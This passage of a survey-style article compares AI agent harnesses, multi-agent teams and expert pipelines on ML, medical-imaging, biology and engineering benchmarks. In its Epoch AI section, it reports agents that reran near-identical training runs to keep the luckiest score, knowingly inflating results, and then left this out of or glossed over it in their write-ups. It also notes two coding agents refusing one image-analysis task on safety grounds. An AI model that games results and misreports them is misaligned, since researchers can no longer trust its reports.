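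The next layer was a search policy. Each session with a shell produced a script and a written account of it, and a later session could start from both. The researchers compared four policies over 24 hours. "Chain" always continues from the latest script, "greedy" continues from the best one, and UCB1 uses a relative of the upper-confidence rule from tree search. The fourth policy makes independent attempts and submits the best. The table also includes Malena, which replaces the separate sessions with a single 24-hour one:

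| Method | Percentile rank of the submission | Percentile rank of the best solution found | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.3 (66.7 to 71.8) | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 (64.3 to 69.4) | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Greedy | 66.2 (63.5 to 68.7) | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain | 64.7 (62.0 to 67.4) | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Independent attempts | 64.2 (61.2 to 67.1) | 71.0 | 6.8 |

No two of the four policies differed reliably. The largest gap was UCB1's lead of 2.7 percentile points over independent attempts, with an interval from −1.4 to +6.6.

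Malena won more medals than each of the four alternatives. It led UCB1 by 6.6 points (interval 0.4 to 12.9), greedy by 6.6 (0.5 to 12.8), chain by 7.7 (1.1 to 14.8) and independent attempts by 11.9 (5.6 to 18.6). The intervals for UCB1 and greedy barely exclude zero, which is weak evidence when there are several comparisons.

The table shows that independent attempts found solutions almost exactly as good as Malena's but fell behind because the harness often submitted the wrong one. This probably happened because each attempt had designed its own validation split, so their validation scores weren't comparable. A single session can use the same split throughout.

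Malena's lead over tree search may depend on being able to check how much time is left, since it has to divide up its 24 hours by itself. Without its tools for checking the remaining time and managing background jobs, its medal rate fell from 59.4% to 50.6%, a loss of 8.9 points (1.7 to 15.9). That is more than its lead over UCB1. Removing only the job tools did no harm, so the drop probably came from losing the time check.

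Other additions made things worse. Automatic messages about elapsed time, sent at four points in the run, lowered the medal rate by 10.6 points (3.7 to 17.9). The messages may have distracted the model, as the researchers suggest. But such a large effect from four short messages is surprising, and with only three or four runs per task, the true effect may well be smaller.

The history of a single long session may outgrow the context window. On ten of the harder tasks, Brilliantov and colleagues cut the window from a million tokens to 64,000, which forced the harness to summarise the history about nine or ten times per run. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, but the intervals were wide and overlapped.

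Extra structure helped the shorter sessions a little. Six additions, including a tool for finding pre-trained models and stricter validation rules, together raised the medal rate of a single session by 5.0 points (1.5 to 8.4). Malena showed no comparable improvement.

A hidden validation set brought no clear benefit here, although it had been the most valuable part of AIRA2. Independent attempts reached a percentile rank of 62.6 after 12 hours with self-grading and 61.6 with hidden validation. The two results are compatible because AIRA2 used its scores to steer a long search, so a false score could misdirect the search repeatedly, whereas independent attempts use their scores only once, to pick the submission. Hiding data also leaves less of it for training.

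### Delegation, parallel copies and messages

Brilliantov and colleagues then tested three ways of turning the single agent into a team: encouraging it to delegate work to subagents, running three copies of it side by side, and letting those copies message each other. They used 14 tasks that were too hard for Gemma 4 31B but not for Kimi K3.

| Version | Medal rate | Medal rate of the best solution found | Single session's lead |
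|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 55.7% | 60.4% | |
| With subagents | 45.2% | 47.0% | 10.5 points (−1.0 to 22.0) |
| Three copies | 52.4% | 60.7% | 3.3 points (−8.2 to 14.9) |
| Three copies with messages | 33.3% | 53.0% | 22.4 points (10.8 to 33.7) |

None of the teams did better than the single session, and the team with messages did much worse. Most of its loss came from choosing which solution to submit. It found medal-winning solutions in 53% of runs but submitted them in only 33%. It is unclear why messages would make the final choice worse. One agent may have passed on a flawed validation method that made poor solutions look good, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

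The loss from messaging may also be smaller than it looks. In a 12-hour version with the time messages switched on for all agents, the loss shrank to 5.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Delegation did slightly better than working alone in that version, by 4.0 points (−6.0 to 14.4), so the evidence against delegation is weak.

The three copies in these teams also got no extra hardware and competed for one GPU, while each of AIRA2's workers had its own. The experiment shows that dividing a fixed amount of computing among more agents didn't help. It leaves open whether a team could use eight GPUs better than one agent could, and Brilliantov and colleagues say they barely explored how strong agents should coordinate.

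### Four published harnesses on equal terms

The ablations used simplified versions of each idea, so the researchers also ran four complete systems with the same backbones, hardware and 24-hour limit. MLEvolve is a tree search in which each step is a separate model call. AiScientist is one agent that can call subagents and keeps written logs of its work. Arbor has a coordinator that maintains a tree of ideas and hands them to other agents for testing, and ScienceFlow runs several exploratory workers in parallel. The medal rates on the 30 repaired tasks were:

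| Backbone | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | not reported |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | not reported | 20.0% | 22.2% | not reported |

With GLM 5.2, Malena beat its best rival, AiScientist, by 15.4 points (8.7 to 21.9). This is Malena's strongest result in the table, but it may overstate its advantage, since most of the ablations also used GLM 5.2, on nearly the same tasks. With Kimi K3, Malena had no medal lead over Arbor, though its percentile rank was still 4.3 points better (1.5 to 7.1). With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor did better, but not reliably.

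Gemma 4 31B is the exception. MLEvolve beat Malena by 10.5 percentile points (6.4 to 14.7) when both used this model, though the difference in medals was within the noise. This is the study's best evidence that a fixed procedure helps a weak model.

The comparison also depends on the rival systems' settings. On ten tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, lowering MLEvolve's reasoning effort from maximum to medium raised its medal rate from 0% to 25%, because shorter reasoning let it try 63 scripts per run instead of about 19. Brilliantov and colleagues kept the medium setting for DeepSeek but ran MLEvolve at maximum effort with the other models, so it may have underperformed with those. They did fix faults in the rival systems and test several other settings, mostly without effect.

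Because MLE-bench uses old public competitions, a model could have memorised solutions. The researchers compared Malena's code with 1,350 public solutions and found no sign of copying. They also ran three of the systems on 40 tasks from NatureBench, where an agent tries to beat the published result of a recent paper in a Nature journal. The table gives the share of tasks on which it succeeded:

| Backbone | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
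|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% (15.0 to 27.5) | 17.5% (12.5 to 22.5) | 10.8% (7.5 to 15.0) |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% (20.0 to 32.5) | 27.1% (20.0 to 35.0) | 11.7% (7.5 to 15.0) |

Malena and AiScientist are indistinguishable here. Agents could check their test score as often as they liked, and the best score counted. This put MLEvolve at a disadvantage because it checked 8 times in a typical run, compared with 16 for Malena and 18 for AiScientist.

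Malena is simple, but it sends its whole history back to the model at every turn, which raises its cost. A run with GLM 5.2 cost an estimated $12.12 in model use, about six times as much as AiScientist's $1.95. But renting the GPU for 24 hours costs between $24 and $85, so the difference matters less than it would on a task that needs no training.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Adding to an agent's harness may not help it solve more tasks. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model, running each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with no significant trend over time (a rank correlation of 0.21, with $p = 0.23$). Token use rose from an average of 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones, partly because the opening prompt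 had grown by 8% and the agent took 18% more turns.

This can happen unnoticed. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, for example, developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. The share of solved tasks stayed at 26%, but token use rose 52%. All the automated software tests passed because none measured the agent's behavior.

The individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%. The two runs of each task disagreed about 12% of the time, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for each release's average. Chance alone would spread 35 identical releases over roughly 10 points. Some releases probably were better than others, but the early peak of 39% was likely partly luck.

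The study also stopped every run after ten minutes. A newer release that takes more turns is more likely to hit that limit, so a longer limit might have revealed some improvement. And the model was fairly weak by the standards of late 2026.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues, by contrast, that the harness increasingly limits what agents can do. It cites SWE-agent, an earlier coding agent, whose developers substantially improved its results on SWE-bench by redesigning the interface between model and computer. Access to a computer also had the largest effect that Brilliantov and colleagues measured, so the two papers conflict less than they first appear to. The doubts concern the value of the search trees, planners and additional agents added on top of that access.

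### General and specialist agents on biological images

A harness can also contain expert knowledge, such as tools and instructions for one scientific field. In *BIABench*, Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps with 16 image-analysis tasks from published biological studies. The tasks include counting cells and outlining nuclei in stained tissue, much like the laboratory's job. Six agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, each ran three times per task. A program scored their output from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the original study's results.

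| Agent | Designed for | Mean score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | general coding | 0.65 | $4.75 |
| Codex | general coding | 0.64 | $0.87 |
| DeepSeek Harness | general coding | 0.58 | $0.67 |
| Biomni | biology | 0.57 | $0.51 |
| Agentic-J | biology | 0.55 | $3.01 |
| CopilotJ | biology | 0.50 | $0.38 |

The general agents had the best score, or tied for it, on 14 of the 16 tasks. But DeepSeek Harness and Biomni scored about the same, so the general agents' advantage comes mostly from Claude Code and Codex. Those two refused one task on safety grounds, and their averages exclude it. Counting it as a zero would lower their averages to about 0.61 and 0.60, still ahead of the rest. The comparison slightly disadvantages some of the specialists, because their developers built them to work alongside a person.

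Scores varied widely between runs of the same agent on the same task. In 40% of agent-task combinations, the best and worst of three runs differed by more than 0.2, and variation between runs accounted for six times as much of the variance in scores as the choice of agent did. When Pan and colleagues took the best of three runs, five of the six agents scored within 0.04 of each other. On the hardest task, measuring small spots in three-dimensional images, no agent on this backbone averaged more than 0.05.

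A second experiment comes close to testing a hand-designed workflow. An expert wrote a detailed protocol for each task, with recommended steps and settings, and DeepSeek Harness attempted the tasks with and without it. With the protocol, the average score rose by only 0.01 for the weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and by less for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on individual tasks changed much more. With V4-Flash, the protocol raised bacterial tracking from 0.32 to 0.94 and lowered cell counting from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of this must be noise, because there were only three runs. Still, a protocol can lead an agent to abandon a method that was already working, and a laboratory would have to test the protocol on its own images to find out whether it does.

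Reviewers can't easily tell which runs succeeded by reading through the work. Pan and colleagues had a language model grade each run's methods and quality control, and these grades correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the results ($r = 0.29$). An expert's grades for 20 runs showed no correlation with accuracy. This weakens one argument for hand-designed workflows, that their steps are easier to inspect, because sensible steps may still produce the wrong count.

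### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of agent teams into 14 types. Their collection contains 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains the three broad categories, which are easy to picture on the nuclei job:

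- **System design:** an agent violates its task or role, or has no rule for when to stop. The reviewer starts rewriting the segmentation code, or keeps asking for one more test.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent ignores what another has told it, drifts off the task or restarts the conversation. The programmer uses 16-bit images after the planner has warned that the model needs 8-bit ones.
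- **Verification:** the team checks the result badly or not at all. The reviewer confirms that the program printed a total and never looks at the outlines.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), citing a smaller, earlier version of the study, reports that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to fix these problems. Cemri and colleagues, as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), also expected that stronger models alone wouldn't be enough.

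The taxonomy helps diagnose a team's failures, but it can't show that teams fail more often than single agents. A single agent can also miss its instructions or skip a check. Only the middle category depends on having several agents, and even that category includes drifting off the task, which a single agent can also do.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two examples from a forecasting experiment. In one, agents criticised each other's estimates until they abandoned a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned thin evidence into a confident probability without checking it. In these cases, using more agents made the forecasts more unanimous or more polished, but not more accurate.

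How agents fail also depends on what they share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their data private. Some of the original failure types, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't occur in this setting, but others become more severe.

Coordination also uses up the token budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for both single agents and teams. A hybrid team took 44.3 turns on average, 6.2 times as many as a single agent. That leaves the team about 110 tokens per turn, compared with roughly 670 for the single agent. An agent can't work out much in 110 tokens, so a team on a fixed budget may use most of it on short exchanges. In the study's statistical model, the number of agents had no detectable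 effect once other factors were taken into account.

### When dividing the work pays

Teams sometimes outperform a single agent. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a team of nine agents with no central planner. Three analyse results and propose experiments, and the other six run the experiments. All nine can read a shared record of the best program so far, every experiment and every dead end. They criticise proposals before using any GPU time to test them, and form new groups when progress stalls.

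On 24 biomedical machine learning tasks, the team of agents reached an average percentile rank of 74.4, compared with 66.1 for a single agent running Karpathy's autoresearch loop with the same underlying model and the same amount of computing for experiments. More than four fifths of that lead came from the nine drug-discovery tasks. The team's prompts included a list of general modelling approaches for each type of task, which could explain part of the lead if the single agent had no such list.

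On Karpathy's training script, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took the single agent 65. Starting from one of its best programs, the team then found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. However, one of the seven was only a recalibration of the starting score, and a single run of each system is a small sample.

The evidence is more convincing for predicting the effects of protein mutations, a task where the team and the single agent each had three runs with the same starting program and number of experiments. The team's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.838 ± 0.004 with the measurements, compared with 0.809 ± 0.006 for the single agent's.

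It is harder to say which part of the team's design helped. When Gao and colleagues removed parts of it, the full team still did best on all four tasks. But on two of them, stopping the agents from commenting on each other's work did more harm than stopping the comments and also hiding the shared record. If both features helped independently, losing both should have been worse. Either the record does harm when agents can't comment, which seems far-fetched, or the differences are partly noise.

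The team also used more tokens than the single agent. Gao and colleagues matched only the computing used for experiments, which is reasonable when experiments are the main expense. It's worth having other agents criticise an idea before a training run that costs several dollars, but the agent might as well run a test that takes two seconds, such as trying a new minimum area on the nuclei images.

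This view also fits the contrast with the copies of Malena, which sent messages while competing for one GPU and could each already search well alone. AutoScientists beat a greedy autoresearch loop, which is a simpler opponent than Malena. Nobody has yet published a comparison of AutoScientists with one long session like Malena's using equal tokens and hardware, which is the comparison a laboratory would most want to see.

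For now, the safest jobs to divide among agents are those whose parts are independent and easy to check. For example, large teams of agents have written mathematical proofs in which a program verifies each piece. A laboratory with three microscopes that use different stains could assign one agent to each microscope's images and test each agent's results against separate hand counts. It would gain little from having one agent denoise the images and another segment them. The right amount of denoising depends on what the segmentation model does with the result, so the two agents would have to discuss every change, while a single agent could try it.

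## Agents compared with pipelines built by experts

A laboratory that already has a specialist's pipeline mainly wants to know whether an agent could match it. Comparing an agent with an expert is harder than comparing two agents, because "the expert" can be anyone from the winner of a large competition to whoever wrote the default settings of a free tool. An agent can lose badly to the competition winner and still beat the default settings. The agents in these studies also had very different amounts of help. Some worked alone for a day, while others had a researcher who checked each stage and started every training run.

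Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging, with one detailed industrial case from mechanical engineering. In chip design, ORFS-agent was tested only against an automatic tuner, so its results don't show how it compares with an experienced designer.

### Twenty medical imaging tasks

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) turns ten medical imaging competitions into 20 tasks, such as outlining stroke damage in brain scans or finding diseased teeth on X-rays. The expert-built pipelines are the competitors' entries, and the winner's score is the reference for each task.

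The three agents were AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, which uses one role to propose ideas and another to make them run. Each agent used GPT-5 as its backbone, worked without human help, and had 24 hours, an 80 GB GPU and a script for scoring its own validation results.

Most of the segmentation tasks use the Dice score,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ is the region the agent outlined and $B$ is the correct one. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. On the stroke task, the winner scored 0.79 and the best of the three agents 0.04. On a task to outline the aorta, the scores were 0.92 and 0.02. These agents hadn't built a slightly worse pipeline than the experts. They had barely built one at all.

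The agents' mean percentile ranged from 4.5 to 12.2. These percentiles understate how well the agents did, because Kenia and colleagues compared each agent only with the top ten people on the leaderboard. An agent that finished 11th out of 200 would be in the 0th percentile. They also averaged ranks over several metrics, which gave some odd results. On one task to outline blood vessels in the brain, AIDE had a Dice score of 0.01 and a percentile of 10, while R&D-Agent had a Dice score of 0.50 and a percentile of 0. The raw scores are easier to interpret, but they are also poor.

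The agents often overlooked nnU-Net, a free framework that inspects a set of medical images and automatically configures the preprocessing, network and training. Many specialists would try it first on a segmentation task. Kenia and colleagues think the agents could find such methods but couldn't judge when to use them, for instance whether a task was truly three-dimensional or whether the hardware was sufficient. The agents also typically used only 10% to 20% of the GPU's memory and ran one experiment at a time.

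### The same tasks seven months later

In July 2026, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, reported results on the same 20 tasks for AMID, a team of coding agents designed for medical imaging. It ran on GPT-5.5 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AMID also had 24 hours per task, but a smaller GPU with 48 GB. It produced valid results on every task, beat the best of the older agents on 19 and tied on the other. Seven of the tasks show the range:

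| Task (metric) | Best of the three older agents | AMID | Competition winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased teeth (average precision) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Cells in microscope images (F1) | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Aorta (Dice) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Stroke damage (Dice) | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Pancreatic tumours, first task (Dice) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Which brain arteries are present, CT (accuracy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
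| Ultrasound enhancement (local correlation) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

Across all 20 tasks, AMID achieved a median of 80% of the winner's score, compared with 39% for the best older agent. This measure is crude because the metrics have different scales, but the difference is too large to be an artefact of it.

AMID matched or passed the winner on four tasks. Whether it beat the experts is less clear, because they were scored on different test sets. Like MLE-bench, ReX-MLE takes its test sets from the competitions' public training data, which leaves the agents with less to train on than the competitors had. On the other hand, a test set taken from the training data is often easier than one collected separately, for example at other hospitals. AMID could also use newer models, such as Cellpose-SAM from 2025, which it adapted for the cell task. Because ReX-MLE's test images were public, a recent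 pre-trained model may have learned from some of them.

AMID also had a good deal of human expertise built in. Its library includes nnU-Net and MONAI, another medical imaging toolkit, as well as a register of pre-trained medical models. Before training, the agents must record details such as the spacing of the image slices, the typical size of the objects, and any risk that images of one patient end up in both the training and validation data. A separate reviewer agent then checks each attempt's data split, scoring and output files before its score counts. For the aorta and stroke tasks, AMID built pipelines in the style of nnU-Net. For the dental task, it combined a small object detector with templates of the dental arch, which turn unordered boxes into numbered teeth.

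To separate the effect of the newer backbone from that of the harness, Liu and colleagues ran the three old harnesses again with GPT-5.5, on three tasks. The table gives the best old harness in each case:

| Task | Old harness, GPT-5 | Old harness, GPT-5.5 | AMID, GPT-5.5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased teeth | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Tissue types in pathology slides | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
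| Which brain arteries are present, MRI | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The newer model accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the pathology slides and none of it on the dental task. Liu and colleagues credit AMID's way of organising and checking the search, which seems fair for the dental task. But they do not report results for GPT-5.5 in Codex without AMID, the comparison that would test this explanation. Brilliantov and colleagues had found that giving a strong model files and a shell helped more than anything they added afterwards, so Codex alone might have done quite well. AMID's dental result also fell from 0.49 to 0.25 when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, though that version did better on the other two tasks.

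Even a good agent can do very well on one medical task and very poorly on another. Gao and colleagues built a team of agents that reached the 99th percentile in a Kaggle competition to detect cancer in small patches of tissue, but only the 5th percentile in one to outline the stomach and bowel in MRI scans.

### Agents with a researcher in charge

Moris and Orlando (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?*, kept a person involved throughout. They divided the work into "skills", which are reusable prompts that each define one job, such as describing the dataset, reviewing the literature or proposing the next experiment. The skills ran in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, a model that was already old by then. Three of their four results come from official competition servers, which score submissions on hidden data:

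| Task | Test score | Winner's score | Rank | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue types in pathology slides | 0.691 | 0.783 | 6th of 15 | 2 |
| Nuclei in pathology slides | 0.624 | 0.658 | 6th of 15 | 4 |
| Skin lesions | 0.490 | 0.609 | 31st of 125 | 5 |

The skin-lesion figures count only methods that used no outside data. The fourth task, classifying dividing cells, took seven days. It has no rank because the test images came from the public part of the data.

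These results look far better than those of the first ReX-MLE agents, but part of the difference comes from how percentile rank is calculated. Placing 31st of 125 gives a percentile rank of 76 by the usual formula, but would give 0 by ReX-MLE's, which only counts the top ten people.

The two pathology tasks allow a more direct comparison because they are also in ReX-MLE. AMID scored 0.56 for tissue and 0.54 for nuclei, compared with 0.69 and 0.62 here, even though AMID used a much newer backbone. The test images differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a supervising researcher and a well-built training framework may have made up for the weaker model here.

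The researcher called each skill in turn, reviewed its output, launched the experiments and monitored them. Nobody had to edit the generated modelling code. However, the "days" cover only the time from the first training run to the final choice of model, excluding the literature review and set-up, and they don't measure the researcher's working hours. Moris and Orlando also acknowledge that they used a single random seed and had no comparison with a human team or AutoML system working under the same budget. The ranks show that this combination of agent and researcher can build a respectable entry within a week, but not how much time it saved.

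The nuclei score fell from 0.717 on the validation set to 0.624 on the test set. Luck probably explains some of the drop, because the model was chosen from up to 100 training runs using only 31 validation images. The dataset also didn't identify patients, so images from one person could have ended up in both training and validation.

### Adapting a tool that experts wrote

The nuclei job described at the start is much smaller than a competition, because the laboratory already has a segmentation model and needs only the right steps before and after it. Wang, Horstmann and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*, tested this kind of adaptation on three published tools. Polaris finds single fluorescent molecules, Cellpose outlines cells, and MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, which in this study were skin lesions. The expert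 baseline was the processing code written by the tools' own developers. For Cellpose, that code rescales the brightness, removes small objects and fills small holes.

The agent was very simple. GPT-4.1 received a description of the data and a list of 98 image-processing functions, and wrote pairs of functions, one to run before the tool and one after. A program scored each pair on 25 to 100 labelled images and returned the result. The neural network never changed. Each tool had 20 runs of 60 attempts, which took a day or two of computing and needed no human help once started.

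| Tool (metric) | Developers' code | Agent | Agent shown experts' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris (F1) | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| Cellpose (average precision) | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.410 |
| MedSAM (sum of two overlap scores, at most 2) | 0.820 | 0.971 | 0.888 |

The agent's reported scores are too high because Wang and colleagues took the 15 function pairs with the best validation scores and reported the highest test score among them. A laboratory couldn't choose a pair this way, because it doesn't know the test answers. Even if all 15 pairs were equally good, luck would put the best test score about 1.7 standard deviations too high. For Cellpose, the gain was 0.007, and a standard deviation of 0.004 would be enough to produce all of it. Changing the agent's model or prompt also gave Cellpose scores from 0.397 to 0.417, so the gain is weak evidence that the agent did better than the experts.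 The MedSAM gain is about twenty times as large, so selection is much less likely to explain all of it.

The comparison is also uneven because Cellpose's developers wrote code that has to work for many laboratories, while the agent adapted its code to one dataset. A specialist who spent two days adjusting Cellpose to the same 100 images would be a fairer comparison, and might do as well. But many laboratories don't have such a specialist and would use the default code, so the comparison is still useful in practice, even if "outperform experts" is too strong. The developers of one of the tools have since merged agent-written functions into their official code.

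One Polaris setting determines how bright a point must be to count as a molecule, and the agent kept choosing values far outside the range that worked. Correcting that one number by hand raised the score sharply, and a classical optimiser could probably have found a better value in a few dozen trials. The agent had used its general knowledge of image processing to pick a default that looked sensible but was wrong for this tool, which is also why the experts' code helped with Polaris. With MedSAM, the experts' code made the results worse, perhaps because it steered the agent away from better combinations of functions.

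### Preparing loads for a jet engine part

In mechanical engineering, the expert-built pipeline is often a company procedure, made up of a document that lists the steps, a set of trusted programs and an engineer who knows how to connect them. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested an agent on one such procedure at GKN Aerospace, a Swedish manufacturer of jet engine components. The agent had to convert forces supplied by the engine's manufacturer into input files for a structural simulation of the turbine rear structure.

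The shape of the part and the simulation were unchanged, but the new delivery of forces differed from the last one in four ways:

- The file was in YAML format instead of JSON.
- The units were imperial instead of metric.
- The attachment points were called "left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard".
- The manufacturer wanted all forces in one direction multiplied by 1.04.

A conventional script would crash on the first of these, and the simulation would fail on the third. The other two are more dangerous because nothing would crash. If a script read pounds of force as newtons, every force would be about 4.4 times too small, and the part would look much stronger than it is.

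DUCTILE divides the work between the agent and trusted software. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, reads the company's procedure, inspects the files, proposes a plan and writes a script that connects the tools. The company's own program processes the loads, and the engineer approves the plan and judges the result. The aim is for every engineering calculation to run in verified software.

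The agent's script did the unit conversion and applied the factor of 1.04. An error in either would change the forces that go into the simulation, and the trusted program would then produce wrong results even while working correctly. Someone still has to check the script, even though the tools around it are verified.

Two engineers tried the system. One approved a seven-step plan, let the agent finish and then inspected the script and the output. The other, who had never worked with such an agent, requested one step at a time. Both got the same files. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues then ran the agent ten more times on the same task without supervision, and it handled all four changes correctly every time. They compared these runs with the first engineer's result with the agent, which another expert had checked independently.

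Ten successes out of ten is a good result, but weak evidence of the reliability that aerospace needs. If the true success rate were $p$, ten successes in a row would have a probability of $p^{10}$, so at 95% confidence the data only show that

$$p \ge 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74$$

An agent that failed one time in four could still have passed. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues calculate that it would take 29 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 90%, and 299 to show 99%. They nonetheless recommend a minimum of ten runs before deployment, because an engineer still reviews the output. More runs of this task would also not show whether the agent can handle a fifth kind of change that nobody had thought to include.

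Nobody measured how long an engineer would have taken without the agent, so the study can't show how much time the agent saves. The system also depended on some less visible human help, because the team had to write down steps during development that experienced engineers had been filling in from memory. A company with mostly unwritten procedures would have to write them down before an agent could follow them.

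### Rediscovering a training method

Machine learning researchers also build pipelines, but their achievement is a new method rather than a careful application of old ones. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. They had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access, but each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars.

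GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after a similar amount of training time, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35% if training time is ignored, but its method made training much slower. Sol's improvement seems to have come from existing methods.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept whichever happened to score highest, although, according to their own records, they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. A researcher using such results would have to check each one, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent do the work.

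The only target tested so far is SDPO, which is a high standard because it is a published success, and many ideas that researchers try are never published. A competent researcher given 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions might well have fallen short of it too. Without a human control group, the 15% measures the agent only against a good paper, so it can't be used to compare the agent with a typical researcher.

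A second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), had a similar outcome. It gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the unpublished papers' authors rejected both results. The article *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* appears to summarise this study.

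### Knowledge, budget or judgement?

In two studies, agents did not do much better when given the experts' methods, which suggests that lack of knowledge is not their main problem. Kenia and colleagues gave the three agents the winners' reports for ten medical competitions from MLE-bench. Of the 30 combinations of agent and competition, the score improved in 9, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in 5. That split could easily be due to chance, but it would be unlikely if the reports helped a lot. Pan and colleagues similarly found that an expert's protocol barely changed the average score on biological images.

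Epoch AI's test also suggests that an agent can have a description of a method and still fail to make it work. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra's partial reconstruction of SDPO reached the highest score of any model, while Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original score.

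Expert knowledge seems to help agents more as working software than as a written description. AMID had nnU-Net ready to run, and NEXUS, the brain-imaging agent, rarely finished without the functions its developers had prepared. If a winner's report mentions only that the team trained on overlapping patches, the agent still has to choose the patch size, fit the patches into memory and join the predictions, whereas a tested function has those decisions built in.

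Giving the agents more time did not consistently improve their results. Kenia and colleagues extended the limit from 24 to 72 hours on four ReX-MLE tasks. The mean percentile rose from 0 to 14.5 for ML-Master and from 25 to 33 for R&D-Agent, but fell from 16.5 to 6 for AIDE. With only four tasks and such an erratic percentile, these changes show little except that there was no dramatic improvement. The agents left most of their GPU's memory unused, so extra hours were unlikely to solve the problem.

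When good methods start slowly, it is hard to tell whether an agent did badly because it had too little time or because it judged the methods poorly. In AMID's ultrasound task, the promising candidates trained two networks against each other, one to produce enhanced images and the other to evaluate them. Such training is unstable at first, and the early scores were poor, so AMID dropped these candidates for a simpler network that learned steadily but ended far below the winner. A specialist would have known that the early scores meant little, and might have spent most of the 24 hours on one long run. A longer time limit would help AMID only if it also stopped dropping slow-starting candidates so early.

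Poor judgement also explains why the Epoch AI agents kept rerunning the same experiment. They had plenty of computing left to try something different, but no good way to tell which idea was worth testing. In DUCTILE, by contrast, the procedure defined a correct result, and the agent only had to find a way to produce it.

Changing the backbone model seems to matter more than Kenia and colleagues concluded. They considered its effect small compared with the agents' structural limits, but on their stroke task, ML-Master's Dice score rose from 0.00 with GPT-5 to 0.46 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.65 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in the same harness. Later results with GPT-5.5 on pathology slides confirm that newer models have closed much of the basic engineering gap. They can read specialised file formats, train a suitable network and submit valid predictions, which the first agents often could not.

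Agents have improved more slowly on tasks where they have to work out what a good result would be. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI staff's work. None of the models, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

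## How runs go wrong

An agent can fail at any point between reading the task and deciding that it has finished. On the nuclei job, the main kinds of failure might look like this:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread task | The agent counts whole cells instead of nuclei. |
| Wrong diagnosis | It blames the denoising filter for an overcount that the scale bar causes. |
| Incomplete fix | It crops the scale bar out of the bottom right corner, but some images have it at the bottom left. |
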